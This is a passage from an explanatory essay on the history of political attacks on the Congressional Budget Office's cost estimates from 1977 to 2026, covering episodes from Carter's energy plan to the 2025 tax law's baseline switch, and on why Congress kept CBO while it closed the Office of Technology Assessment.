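The bill would also require agencies to give CBO the information it reasonably requests. But this wouldn't have resolved the argument over tax enforcement, because the IRS hadn't kept track of the money.

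At the November 2025 hearing, members also pressed CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, on the benefits of an independent audit, according to the House Budget Committee's *Top Moments* (2025). The House sent Barr's bill to the Budget Committee the day he introduced it, and Congress Docket's *CBO Scoring Accountability Act* (2025) lists no action since. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

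A narrower version might work better. Congress could pick a few important provisions when it passes a law, tell the responsible agencies what data to collect from the start, and pay CBO to report on the provisions after three and six years.

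## Attacks on unwelcome estimates, 1977 to 2026

Politicians attack CBO's estimates before Congress votes, while the numbers can still help or hurt a bill. CBO usually finds out how accurate a projection was long after the vote, so the outcome of these fights has had little to do with who turned out to be right. For instance, CBO was badly wrong about the deficit in 1981 but came out of that fight with a better reputation.

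### President Carter's energy plan

In April 1977, President Jimmy Carter proposed taxes, tax credits and regulations to reduce oil imports. His administration expected the plan to save 4.5 million barrels a day by 1985, but in *Statement of Alice M. Rivlin*, Rivlin (1977) told a House subcommittee that CBO expected about 3.6 million. Two-thirds of the gap came from industry, because CBO expected fewer new factories to burn coal than the administration did. Most of the rest came from insulation that CBO expected homeowners to install even without the plan. Rivlin also briefed reporters. Carter had called the energy crisis the moral equivalent of war, and she remarked that "one does not see this" in his plan, according to Cahill, in *The Congressional Budget Office*, a review of Joyce's book about the agency. Cahill calls the briefing audacious for a congressional staff official. The analysis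 upset Carter's allies, but committees in both chambers had asked for it, which gave Rivlin some protection. Congress passed a weaker plan in 1978, without Carter's tax on crude oil. CBO probably had little effect on the outcome, since the tax had powerful opponents anyway.

CBO also estimated that Carter's welfare plan would cost $17 billion, more than triple the White House figure. The Los Angeles Times' *CBO Director Fiercely Adheres to Nonpartisan Course* (1994) says this estimate alone killed the plan, which is likely an exaggeration too.

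### Reagan's forecasts

In his first budget, President Ronald Reagan proposed a large tax cut and a defense buildup, and still promised to balance the budget by 1984. CBO expected a deficit of about $50 billion that year because it forecast slower economic growth and higher costs for the president's program than the administration did.

On a visit to the Capitol in March 1981, Reagan called CBO's figures "phony." He then conceded that this "probably wasn't the proper word to use" and settled on "differing assumptions," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan hits budget-figure charge* (1981). David Stockman, the director of OMB, invited reporters into his office and told them that CBO had ignored how drastically Reagan was changing policy.

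The administration also wanted to remove Rivlin. Republicans had just won the Senate, which could have dismissed her without the Democratic House. But Pete Domenici, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, refused. In Joyce's account at Brookings in 2015, Domenici replied that she was doing a good job and that Congress didn't treat CBO that way. Rivlin stayed until 1983.

Muris (2000), in *Ronald Reagan and the Rise of Large Deficits*, compared the forecasts of March 1981 with what happened. Muris had worked in Reagan's budget office and was defending Reagan's record, but his figures show that both sides were wrong by much more than the gap they were fighting over.

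| Forecast for 1982 | Administration | CBO | Private forecasters | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth after inflation | 4.2 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | −1.9 percent |
| Inflation | 8.3 percent | 9.2 percent | 8.6 percent | 6.0 percent |
| Growth of the economy in dollars | 12.8 percent | 11.9 percent | 12.6 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Error in the deficit from wrong economic assumptions | $70 billion | $61 billion | $56 billion | |

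Tax revenue depends on the size of the economy in dollars, which grows when output or prices rise. The administration expected faster output growth and lower inflation than CBO did, so their forecasts of the dollar total were fairly close. Nobody foresaw the deep recession or how quickly inflation would fall.

The deficit for fiscal 1982 was $128 billion. The administration had forecast $45 billion, and the Congressional Budget Office had expected about $65 billion even after the tax cut became law. In July 1981 the office had projected a $209 billion surplus by 1986 if Congress rejected all of Reagan's program.

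Muris makes a good case that the administration's forecast for 1982 was only mildly optimistic by the standards of the time, but his case is weaker for later years. The administration expected the economy to grow by 5 percent in 1983 and 4.5 percent in 1984, while CBO expected 2.7 and 3 percent.

In the Miller Center's *Interview with Alice Rivlin* (2014), an oral history recorded in 2002, Rivlin said of her dispute with Stockman, "We were both way wrong." People remembered that CBO had predicted a bigger deficit than Reagan had, but mostly forgot that CBO's estimate was also far off. Rivlin thought she had been lucky to leave with a reputation as a straight shooter.

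That autumn, Stockman, the Republican budget director, suggested to Rivlin that they compare economic assumptions before the next budget to avoid another public fight. She went to his office with the chief economists of both Budget Committees. When she got back, Domenici, the Republican chairman who had saved her job, and Ernest Hollings, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, summoned her and scolded her like a "naughty child." They accepted that she hadn't colluded with Stockman, but said that the meeting looked bad and that they couldn't explain it to their colleagues.

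Reagan failed to remove Rivlin or change her forecast, but Congress still based its budget for 1982 on economic assumptions close to his and passed the tax cut. Rivlin recalled that the Budget Committees occasionally told CBO which assumptions to use, a practice called directed scoring. She said the committees voted on the economic forecast one year, though she couldn't remember which. The assumptions were never too wild, she said, because that would have damaged the committees' own credibility.

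### The Clinton health plan

President Bill Clinton's 1993 health plan would have guaranteed insurance to everyone. Employers would have paid most of the premiums, with subsidies for some firms and for poorer families. Most people under 65 would have bought their insurance through regional health alliances, purchasing groups that the states would set up.

CBO's director, Robert Reischauer, was a Democrat who had worked on Robert Kennedy's presidential campaign, and Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress. A friend quoted by the Los Angeles Times said Reischauer felt strongly that the health care system needed dramatic reform. On February 8, 1994, he presented CBO's analysis of Clinton's health plan. The analysis caused trouble for Clinton over the plan's cost and its place in the federal budget.

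The administration had estimated that the plan would reduce deficits by about $60 billion from 1995 through 2000. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of the Administration's Health Proposal* estimated that it would increase them by more than $70 billion. The biggest reason for the difference was the subsidies for employers. CBO expected higher premiums than the administration did, which made every subsidy more expensive. It also expected low-wage workers to become concentrated in the small firms that qualified for subsidies, and its method captured more of the wage differences between firms.

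CBO played down this disagreement, calling the $130 billion gap small compared with the uncertainty. It expected the effect on the deficit to be negligible by 2004 and projected that by then the plan would reduce the country's health spending by $150 billion a year. Clinton said he could easily fix the difference in the deficit figures.

The second point was harder to fix. CBO concluded that the alliances would operate mainly as agents of the federal government, although the White House had presented them as outside it. The plan would legally entitle people to benefits and force employers and households to pay for them, so CBO said the premiums belonged in the federal accounts as government receipts. It never called them a tax, and it suggested listing them separately, as the budget does with Social Security.

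Newt Gingrich, then the second-ranking House Republican, said the analysis supported his party's arguments that the plan would make the government 20 percent larger and that it was the largest tax increase in history. The analysis also created a procedural problem. The Christian Science Monitor's *CBO's Hard Choice on Health Package* explained that if the premiums counted as federal money, the plan would have to follow the Senate's special rules for budget bills, which could force Democrats to break it into pieces.

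A White House aide complained to the Los Angeles Times that "a bunch of budget wonks" were turning a serious debate into an argument about accounting rules. John Dingell, the Democrat who chaired the House energy committee, dismissed the matter as "theological." They had a point, since families would have paid the same premiums however the government recorded them. CBO said its role in the decision was strictly advisory and urged Congress to settle the question by law.

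Domenici defended Reischauer, saying that "he called it as he saw it." A senior Democratic Senate aide praised Reischauer's "stunning bravery," and Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee joined Republicans in applauding him. The Democrats' praise was more significant, because defending Reischauer was easier for a Republican like Domenici. Reischauer himself seemed less happy. He told the committee that he had "a great sense of foreboding" about how people would use his report.

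Clinton's plan died in September without a floor vote in either chamber. Insurers had run an expensive campaign against it and Democrats were divided, so it might well have failed even with a more favorable estimate.

Republicans won both chambers that November, and some promptly demanded Reischauer's removal. They regarded him as a partisan Democrat, although his analysis had given them some of their best arguments earlier that year. Dick Armey, the incoming House majority leader, said he would replace Reischauer in January with a believer in supply-side economics, the theory that tax cuts produce enough growth to recover much of their cost.

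By late December, Armey was backing away. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Liberal Withdraws Name for White House Budget Post* (1994), Republicans worried that people wouldn't take their economic policies seriously if they installed an ideologue at CBO, and several of their top candidates had turned down the job. The new director, June O'Neill, was not the kind Armey had promised. Reischauer's term ended on January 3, 1995, but he stayed until she replaced him on March 1, a date the Congressional Record confirms.

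O'Neill soon had powerful critics of her own. In 1996, CBO estimated that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies chartered by Congress, had received a hidden federal subsidy of $6.5 billion the year before and had kept about a third of it instead of passing it on to home buyers. A Fannie Mae spokesman called the analysts "economic pencil brains." In a speech at CBO's fortieth-anniversary celebration, published by Brookings, Rivlin singled out O'Neill's refusal to give in to the company's supporters. Fannie Mae had many allies in Congress but no formal say over CBO's budget or leadership. In 2008, the federal government had to take control of both companies.

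Gingrich, by then Speaker, spent much of 1998 criticizing the accuracy of O'Neill's projections. He had some reason to, because the economic boom kept bringing in more revenue than CBO expected. The two appeared to have made peace after several meetings, according to Government Executive's *Embattled CBO director to step down* (1998). O'Neill still declined a second term that October.

### The Affordable Care Act

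Douglas Elmendorf had worked on the Clinton analysis as a young economist, and he was running CBO when President Barack Obama took up health reform in 2009. That July, Elmendorf told senators that the Democrats' bills would raise federal health spending instead of slowing it. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, suggested that he run for Congress, and Obama invited him to the White House, which Republicans criticized as pressure. The committees then rewrote their bills to get better scores. In its last estimate before the final votes in March 2010, CBO projected that the legislation, including a companion bill, would save $143 billion over ten years. In January 2011, CBO estimated that repealing the law would add $230 billion to deficits, and Speaker John Boehner replied that CBO was "entitled to their opinion." The new Republican House majority had already exempted repeal from its own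 rule against increasing the deficit, so the House passed it anyway, but it failed in the Senate. Gingrich, who was running for president, called CBO a "reactionary socialist institution" and wanted to abolish it. But Boehner joined in reappointing Elmendorf that year.

### The Republican health bills of 2017

President Donald Trump and a Republican Congress tried to replace the Affordable Care Act in 2017. CBO's director was Keith Hall, whom Republicans had chosen two years earlier. CBO published a series of estimates as the bills changed.

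| Bill | Date of estimate | More people uninsured in 2026 | Reduction in deficits over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First House version | March 13 | 24 million | $337 billion |
| Version the House passed | May 24 | 23 million | $119 billion |
| First Senate version | June 26 | 22 million | $321 billion |

The savings pleased Republicans, but the insurance losses dominated the news. Tom Price, Trump's health secretary, said he strenuously disagreed with the first estimate. As House Budget chairman in 2015, Price had helped choose Hall. OMB director Mick Mulvaney said the time for relying on CBO had "probably come and gone," and he alleged that an analyst who had worked in the Clinton administration was politically biased, according to Courthouse News. The White House released a video attacking CBO's accuracy.

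The House passed its bill on May 4 by 217 votes to 213, almost three weeks before CBO published its estimate of the final version's likely effects. Republican senators couldn't vote without an estimate because they were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Its rules required them to show that their bill saved enough money.

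The Ethics and Public Policy Center (2017), a conservative think tank, offered a more careful critique. It rejected Mulvaney's charge, writing that "the CBO is not politically biased," and looked for flaws in the estimate instead.

CBO expected 14 million people to lose or drop their insurance almost immediately, mostly because the bill would end the penalty for going without it. But research published the year before, by a team that included the economist Jonathan Gruber, had found little sign that people responded to the details of that penalty. CBO also had to guess how states would use new powers to loosen insurance rules. It assumed that states with half the population would leave the rules alone, states with a third would make modest changes, and states with the remaining sixth would go further. Slightly different guesses could have changed the totals substantially.

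Another problem, according to the critique, was that Democrats had adjusted Obama's law so closely to CBO's model that almost any departure from the law would look bad in that model. For example, CBO estimated nearly the same coverage under the Republican bill as under a 2015 bill that would have repealed the subsidies without replacing them, even though the Republican bill spent almost half a trillion dollars on insurance.

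Republicans had caused part of the problem. On instructions from the Budget Committees, CBO measured the bill against its March 2016 baseline instead of the newer one from January 2017. The older baseline had 18 million people with marketplace insurance in 2026 under existing law, and the newer one had 13 million. Using the higher number made the estimated loss of coverage larger. The think tank suspected that Republican leaders accepted the older baseline because it also made the bill look cheaper.

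The critics were at least partly right about the penalty. Congress abolished it starting in 2019, and the number of uninsured people rose by less than 2 million between 2017 and 2019. But CBO had also expected the House bill to leave 14 million fewer people on Medicaid in 2026, largely because the bill would have cut the program's funding, so it would very probably have caused large coverage losses even if ending the penalty had no effect. The think tank agreed with CBO that the number of uninsured people would rise.

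In July, Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, proposed abolishing CBO's Budget Analysis Division, which writes the cost estimates. His amendment to a spending bill would have eliminated 89 jobs and cut $15 million from CBO's budget. He used a revived House rule that lets members target particular groups of federal employees in such bills. Mark Meadows, who led the conservative House Freedom Caucus, suggested that CBO could instead combine estimates from four think tanks: the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute, Brookings and the Urban Institute.

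All eight former directors of CBO, appointed under both parties, wrote to congressional leaders to object to the attacks on the agency. A few days later, on July 26, the House rejected Griffith's amendment by 309 votes to 116 and a related one from Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, by 314 to 107. But the House had about 240 Republicans, so close to half of them probably voted to eliminate the jobs of the people who write CBO's cost estimates.

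Two days later the last Republican health bill failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49. Susan Collins of Maine, one of the three Republicans who voted against it, had cited CBO's analysis when she came out against an earlier version.

The House Budget Committee then held five hearings on CBO. At the last one, in March 2018, Rivlin pointed out that some of the members who criticized CBO also wanted it to take on more work. By then, Congress did not want to punish the agency. It raised CBO's funding from about $46.5 million in 2017 to about $49.9 million in 2018, partly to pay for more transparency.

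Democrats had a similar temptation in 2021, when CBO's estimates hindered President Joe Biden's plans. Political Wire's *Democrats May Fire CBO Chief* (2021) quotes a Mother Jones report that congressional Democrats were privately discussing whether to dismiss the director, Phillip Swagel, and find an economist "willing to give Democrats the scores they're looking for." They did not dismiss him. The report relied on private conversations, so it is hard to know how serious the idea was.

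### The 2025 tax law

President Trump's main domestic bill in 2025 extended tax cuts from 2017 that were due to expire that December, added new tax cuts, and reduced spending on Medicaid and food benefits. On June 4, CBO published its $2.4 trillion estimate for the House version and projected that 10.9 million more people would be uninsured in 2034.

The White House had started attacking CBO before the estimate came out. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, claimed that no CBO employee had given money to a Republican since 2000. Even if true, this had no bearing on whether the estimate was wrong, and the director responsible for the estimate had worked for George W. Bush. Trump called the agency "Democrat inspired" and accused it of deliberately forecasting growth of only 1.8 percent a year. The growth complaint did concern CBO's forecast, but Federal Reserve policymakers also expected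 long-run growth of about 1.8 percent.

On the day it published the House estimate, CBO also estimated that Trump's new tariffs would reduce deficits by $2.8 trillion over ten years if he kept them in place. Administration officials who had rejected CBO's view of the tax bill quoted that figure.

The Senate found a more effective response than calling CBO partisan. Republicans were using reconciliation again, and under its rules, a bill can't increase deficits after the budget period, which in this case ended in 2034. That restriction was a large part of why the 2017 tax cuts had expiry dates. Measured against a current-law baseline, making the cuts permanent would have raised deficits in every year after 2034 and broken the rule.

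Budget law lets each chamber's Budget Committee determine the figures used to enforce such rules. Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, said he would use a current-policy baseline instead. Republicans argued that his authority was clear enough that they didn't need a ruling from the parliamentarian, who normally advises the Senate on its rules. Democrats objected, and on June 30 the Senate backed Graham 53 to 47.

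CBO had published estimates of the Senate bill on both baselines over the preceding weekend.

| | Current-law baseline | Current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the expiring 2017 tax cuts | They end after 2025 | They continue |
| Apparent cost of extending them | About $3.8 trillion | Nothing |
| Effect of the whole bill on deficits, 2025–2034 | Increase of $3.3 trillion | Reduction of $0.5 trillion |

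Both columns showed the same bill, but in one the $3.8 trillion was part of the baseline and so was not included in the bill's cost.

Supporters of the switch could point out that the normal baseline treats expiring spending programs more favorably than expiring tax cuts. Couchman (2025), of the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, urged Congress to standardize the baseline in a statement to the House Budget Committee, *Further opportunities for the Congressional Budget Office to support Congress*. Treating taxes and spending alike is a reasonable goal.

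The problem is that the Senate changed the method halfway through. Suppose Congress passes a tax cut worth $100 billion a year that expires after five years. On a current-law baseline, the score is $500 billion. If Congress then extends the cut for another five years and uses a current-policy baseline, the extension's score is zero. The cut costs $1 trillion over the ten years, but only half of that appears in any score. This is roughly what happened with the 2017 tax cuts, whose expiry dates had made them look cheaper when they passed. The 2025 bill also set expiry dates for some of its new tax cuts, such as the one for tips.

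The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50 on July 1, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on July 4. Later that month CBO estimated, again using a current-law baseline, that the final law would increase deficits by $3.4 trillion.

The baseline switch took away CBO's power to block the bill, because Graham's chosen figure was the one that counted under the Senate's rules. But CBO calculated and labeled both results, and nobody ordered it to withhold the $3.3 trillion figure. Newspapers mostly reported that figure, Democrats quoted it constantly, and any senator who voted for the bill could have read it beforehand. Because Graham didn't need CBO to agree with him, CBO never had to choose between its judgment and its relationship with the committee.

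The vote also set a precedent. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and could use the same method to make extending an expiring benefit look free.

### Proposals to replace or reform CBO's estimates

Some Republicans wanted to let committees bypass CBO. A House bill introduced on March 31, 2025, before the fight over the tax law peaked, would let most committee chairs get cost estimates from a private accounting firm instead. Congress Docket's *REPEAL CBO Requirements Act* (2025) says that chairs could choose only from the ten largest firms registered with the federal board that oversees auditors, and that the Appropriations Committees would be excluded.

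A second opinion could be useful, since CBO makes mistakes and has little competition. But the bill would let a chairman who wants a low estimate choose the firm that produces it. The firm would presumably want more work from Congress, and many of its other clients would have a stake in the bills it estimates. Large accounting firms also have no special expertise in predicting how many people will sign up for Medicaid. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and nothing has happened since. It will expire with this Congress in early January.

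The House Budget Committee's hearing on CBO in November 2025 was much milder than the White House's attacks. Besides the questions about audits and tax enforcement described earlier, it drew suggestions for giving CBO more to do. Couchman wanted the office to include interest costs in every estimate and to merge with the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation. He also floated letting CBO make recommendations, which would end Rivlin's rule against them. Congress hasn't adopted any of these ideas.

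In 2026, critics accused CBO of discouraging tax cuts by underestimating revenue. By early December, neither chamber had voted to dismiss Swagel.

### Which attacks succeeded

Politicians have aimed at four things: the director, CBO's money, its methods, and the way Congress uses its numbers.

| Target | Main attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The director | 1981, 1994, 2021 | No director lost the job before a term ended |
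| The budget | 2017 | The House rejected both amendments |
| The methods | 1981, 2017, 2025 | CBO withdrew none of the disputed estimates, though it later changed some methods |
| The use of the number | 1981, 2011, 2017, 2025 | The majority got its way in at least one chamber each time |

Attacks on directors have failed in the middle of a term, but new majorities have had more success when a term was ending, as Republicans did with Reischauer. Even then they got less than they wanted, because most of the available replacements were economists who cared about their reputations.

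Only the 2017 fight led to votes on amendments to cut CBO's funding, although Congress could cut it in any year's spending bill. Both amendments lost by almost three to one. A cut of only a few percent would be harder to notice and might be easier to pass.

Complaints about CBO's methods have had mixed results, which is probably how it should be. After 2017, CBO reduced its estimate of the insurance penalty's effect, which critics had challenged with decent evidence. Supporters of tax cuts won a requirement for dynamic scores, but these made their 2025 bill look more expensive. Changing a method in advance is therefore an unreliable way to get a particular answer.

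The attacks that worked limited the effect of CBO's estimates and left the agency itself alone. Congress adopted a president's forecast in 1981, exempted a bill from the deficit rule in 2011, voted on a bill in 2017 before CBO's estimate arrived, and switched the baseline in 2025. Each move took only an ordinary majority using powers it already had, and nobody had to be accused of bias. None of them prevented CBO from publishing its own estimate, and the 2017 estimate still helped defeat the bill in the Senate.

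## Why Congress has kept the office

Congress could close CBO just by leaving it out of a yearly spending bill, without repealing its statute or dismissing its director. That is roughly how it closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), its science advisory office, in 1995. One explanation for CBO's survival is that Congress can't easily pass budgets and major laws without an estimate of what they cost.

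Unlike the Federal Reserve, which funds itself, CBO has to ask Congress for money every year, so protected funding can't be why Congress has kept the office. CBO received $74.8 million for fiscal 2026. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations*, Swagel told a House subcommittee that CBO had 274 employees in March 2026 and would have to shrink to about 268 because payroll and cybersecurity costs were rising. He requested $76.3 million for 2027, enough for 285 people. About 85 percent of that would go to pay and benefits, so even a small cut would eliminate jobs.

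CBO does have one small protection. The president must include its funding request in the federal budget without changing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026), so OMB can't cut the request of the office that checks its figures. Congress can still cut it.

### Where Congress needs a number

Congress enforces its yearly budget resolution mainly through points of order and reconciliation, as Budget Counsel (2018) explains. A point of order is an objection that a bill breaks a rule, and it can block the bill unless members vote to waive the rule.

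CBO expected the job-training bill from the first section to cost $60 billion over ten years, while OMB expected it to cost $30 billion. If the budget resolution left the committee $50 billion to spend, the bill would break the limit by CBO's estimate but not by OMB's. Waiving most budget limits in the Senate takes 60 votes, so the choice of estimate could determine whether the sponsors need 51 votes or 60. The limits are weaker in the House, where a simple majority can waive them.

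Pay-as-you-go rules give sponsors another reason to care about the estimate. Under a 1990 law, Congress had to offset tax cuts and new spending on benefit programs with savings or tax increases elsewhere, or automatic spending cuts would follow. If the job-training program fell under such a rule, its sponsors would need $60 billion in offsets by CBO's estimate but $30 billion by OMB's. OMB calculated the automatic cuts under the 1990 law, but the House and Senate have also had their own pay-as-you-go rules, which normally rely on CBO's figures. Congress has often exempted expensive bills from these rules.

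Reconciliation is probably the main reason Congress needs CBO. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, because the law limits debate on it to 20 hours, but somebody has to estimate whether it meets its budget targets.

Congress didn't plan for reconciliation to become so important. Joyce describes it as a minor part of the 1974 Act, meant for adjusting spending bills each September to fit the final budget resolution. In 1981, Reagan's budget director moved it to the spring so that Congress had time to make large changes. Both parties have since used it to pass major laws that the other party opposed.

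Senators also need estimates to apply the Byrd rule, a 1985 restriction that, among other things, bars provisions whose budget effects are only "incidental" to their purpose. When Democrats tried to put a $15 minimum wage in a 2021 reconciliation bill, supporters cited CBO's estimate that it would add tens of billions of dollars to deficits as evidence that its budget effect was more than incidental. The Senate parliamentarian still ruled the provision out.

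Members sometimes insist on an estimate when no rule requires one. In November 2021, several House Democrats refused to vote on President Biden's Build Back Better bill, a package of social and climate spending, until CBO had finished estimating its cost. The House passed the bill the morning after CBO finished. *Broken Budgeting* (Sarin, 2026) cites accounts of that episode as evidence of how much weight CBO's estimates carry. It also cites the legal scholars Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman, who found that congressional drafters "routinely change bill text" because of the estimates.

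CBO also does a lot of less visible work. While Congress was considering the fiscal 2026 defense bill, CBO analyzed 2,809 amendments from 419 members (Congressional Budget Office, 2026), more than three-quarters of Congress. Many of those members had probably disliked some CBO estimate, but closing the office would have made their own work harder.

None of these procedures strictly requires the estimate to come from CBO. The Budget Committees ultimately decide which figures count, as the Senate showed when it switched baselines in 2025. Congress could also waive its rules more often or buy estimates from someone else. Congress needs a scorekeeper to follow its procedures, but they don't fully explain why it has kept an independent one.

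### Why a majority would tolerate a neutral scorekeeper

A party in power might prefer an obedient scorekeeper, but the other party would eventually inherit it. Control of the House changed in 1995, 2007, 2011, 2019 and 2023, and it will change again in January 2027.

If an obedient CBO let the party in power pass one extra major bill in each Congress, a party that expected to hold power half the time could expect its opponents to pass as many extra bills as it did. If it disliked their bills as much as it liked its own, it would gain nothing overall. Both parties would also have estimates that nobody believed.

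This argument has two weaknesses. A majority that captures CBO gains immediately and loses only later, so one in a hurry may not care about the loss. Leaving CBO alone also doesn't stop the other party from capturing it later. Restraint only makes sense if each party expects the other to return it, and the law doesn't guarantee that either will.

It also fits some of the history badly. Democrats held the House continuously from 1955 to 1995, so for CBO's first twenty years they had little reason to fear losing their majority, yet they didn't turn CBO into a party office. A better explanation for that period may be that Republicans held the White House for most of it. A CBO that both parties respected was more useful to Democrats for challenging Reagan's forecasts than an obviously Democratic one would have been.

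Republicans used CBO in the same way after they won Congress in 1994. President Clinton had pledged to use CBO's assumptions in his first budget, and Republicans tried to hold him to that in the 1995 budget fight. CBO's economic assumptions were more pessimistic than OMB's, so balancing the budget under them would take larger cuts, which many Republicans wanted. The dispute contributed to two government shutdowns totaling 26 days. The law that ended the first shutdown committed Clinton and Congress to balancing the budget by 2002, as estimated by CBO.

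A credible CBO also restrains presidents before they publish anything. Former career staff at OMB told Joyce that they often tried to talk political appointees out of exaggerated claims by warning them that CBO would produce its own figure. Appointees would have little reason to heed that warning if everyone expected CBO's figure to be partisan.

### The office Congress closed

The first shutdown began about six weeks after the same Republican Congress had closed OTA. Congress had created OTA in 1972, two years before CBO, and partly for the same reason. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (Kunkle 1995) concludes that the most important factor in OTA's creation was Congress's desire for technical advice independent of the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Representative Chuck Mosher, who complained in the House debate that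 members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in executive agencies.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied subjects such as energy, medicine, defense and computing. Congressional committees requested the studies, outside experts reviewed them, and OTA released them to Congress and the public at the same time. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* puts OTA's staff at 200 and its output at nearly 750 reports and other products over 23 years. OTA's main studies set out several policy options and left the choice to Congress.

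On paper, OTA had better protection from partisan control than CBO has.

| | CBO | OTA |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the director | Speaker and president pro tempore | A board of six Democrats and six Republicans, with half from each chamber |
| Director's term | Four years | Six years |
| Who could dismiss the director | Either chamber | The board |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Typical work | Cost estimates, often within days or weeks | Studies that often took a year or more |
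| Required for most bills that committees approve | Yes | No |
| Committees that depended on it | The two Budget Committees | None in particular |

OTA's board was evenly split between the parties, so neither could choose or dismiss the director alone. But a majority in Congress could stop funding the office without the board's agreement. On July 27, 1995, House and Senate negotiators settled on a spending bill that ended OTA's funding (Sternberg, *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*). That September, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) described an office "widely praised for offering impartial advice" that would close at the end of the month.

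The new Republican majority wanted to cut costs and had promised to start with Congress itself. Graves and Schuman (2019), in *Fact Sheet*, link OTA's closure to that kind of pledge. The pledge helps explain why Republicans wanted to close something, but it does little to explain why they chose OTA, since CBO was about the same size and each office cost a little over $20 million a year.

OTA also had few powerful supporters. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* quotes Robert Filner, a former Democratic congressman and historian of science, as saying that Speaker Newt Gingrich "had to cut something" and that OTA "didn't have much political support." Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on OTA's board, led an effort to save it, and in June 1995 the House voted to keep a smaller version. The Senate did not agree, and the negotiators dropped the plan.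 Houghton valued the office, but no committee would have lost much power without it.

Republicans had grievances against both offices, so revenge alone doesn't seem to explain why Congress closed OTA but kept CBO. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) says OTA was "killed off over a political grudge," and OTA's skeptical reports on missile defense in the 1980s had certainly annoyed conservatives. But some Republicans had also demanded the removal of CBO's director a few months before OTA closed, and Republicans replaced him without closing the office.

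Other critics said that OTA was biased, that it duplicated work available elsewhere, and that its reports arrived too late to be useful. Members of Congress had already raised the concern about duplication when they were deciding whether to create the office. The complaint about speed was probably more damaging, because a committee planning to vote in June couldn't wait for a study due the following spring, and no rule required it to. OTA's reports only occasionally had a clear effect on Congress, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*.

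OTA's slowness mattered more because the office had no required role in passing bills. CBO also writes long studies that committees can ignore, but members keep returning to it for cost estimates. If OTA had been required to assess every bill on energy or medicine before a vote, it would have had to work faster, and members would have noticed immediately when it closed.

The same Congress gave CBO more work in March 1995, when it passed a law requiring CBO to identify bills that would impose large costs on state, local and tribal governments or on private companies. Congress had mostly ignored CBO's earlier estimates of such costs, but the new law let members raise a point of order against a bill that imposed large costs on state, local or tribal governments without paying for them. By 2023, the threshold for costs to those governments was $99 million a year.

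Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so the office still exists in law. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive it, but the final spending law left the money out. Congress has instead expanded GAO's work on technology.

### Procedure, people and luck

Rocco argues in *Keeping Score* (2021) that CBO's reputation for neutral expertise can't explain why it has lasted, because Congress has cut back other offices with similar reputations. He gives more weight to CBO's political supports and to Congress's growing investment in budget analysis. In Joyce's summary of the study, persistent deficits kept CBO's work relevant, and the Budget Committees defended CBO because it added to their own power. Members with complaints also tried to get better answers from the office, for example by asking for dynamic scores, instead of closing it.

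CBO's reputation still matters, although Rocco is right that a good reputation wasn't enough to save OTA. If most people had thought CBO was a Republican office, Clinton could have dismissed the Republicans' demand for CBO figures in 1995. A required role gives members a reason to consult a scorekeeper, but they also need a reason to accept its answer, which a good reputation provides.

People who credit CBO's founders can point to its early years, before most of these procedures mattered. Congress first used reconciliation in 1980 and didn't pass the pay-as-you-go law until 1990. Until then, CBO was mainly required to produce estimates that committees could ignore. It could easily have become a small staff working for whoever chaired the Budget Committees.

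In March 1975, Alice Rivlin held a meeting to plan the new agency. One idea was to separate the analysts who estimate costs from those who write longer policy studies, and CBO still works that way. She ran the office for more than eight years, and her Republican successor kept its staff and rules. Joyce (2021), in *Testimony of Philip G. Joyce*, told a House committee that CBO's story "is as much a story about leadership as about budgeting." He also credited the Budget Committees' leaders for choosing responsible directors and protecting the office.

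The effect of the staff's culture is harder to separate from the effect of the leadership, since the directors hired the staff. The best evidence that culture matters is that CBO has had ten directors from both parties without an obvious change in how it works. But OTA's staff also had a strong professional culture, and Congress still defunded the office.

Luck also helped. Many Republicans distrusted Rivlin at first, because she had worked for Democratic administrations and CBO's earliest disputes were with President Ford. Then Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, won the White House, and CBO criticized his energy plan. If Ford had won the close 1976 election, CBO would have spent its first six years disagreeing only with Republican presidents, and Rivlin might not have had a Republican defender in 1981. The large deficits of the 1980s made budget estimates more important. CBO's role in reconciliation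 was also partly luck, because the people who wrote the 1974 Act didn't expect the procedure to matter much.

These explanations probably apply to different periods. Rivlin and the Budget Committees gave CBO time to earn a reputation, so when Congress tightened its budget rules in the 1980s and 1990s, it already had an office it trusted to supply the numbers. Since then, the rules have given members a reason to keep CBO even when they dislike its estimates. CBO has survived even though, in Joyce's view, Congress has given little attention to reducing deficits for at least 15 years.

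OTA's closure shows that a bipartisan board, a ban on recommendations and a good reputation are not enough, even together, to keep an office open. They may still help, since CBO shares two of them with OTA and might not have lasted without them. The comparison also doesn't prove that a required role saved CBO, because the offices differed in their subjects, speed and allies too, and any of these could have made the difference.

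Congress's treatment of GAO is a little more evidence for the explanation based on Congress's needs. The Congress that closed OTA also cut GAO's budget by about a quarter over two years, so GAO fared better than OTA but worse than CBO. The explanation would predict this, because GAO does much more required work than OTA did, but Congress can usually pass a bill without hearing from it.

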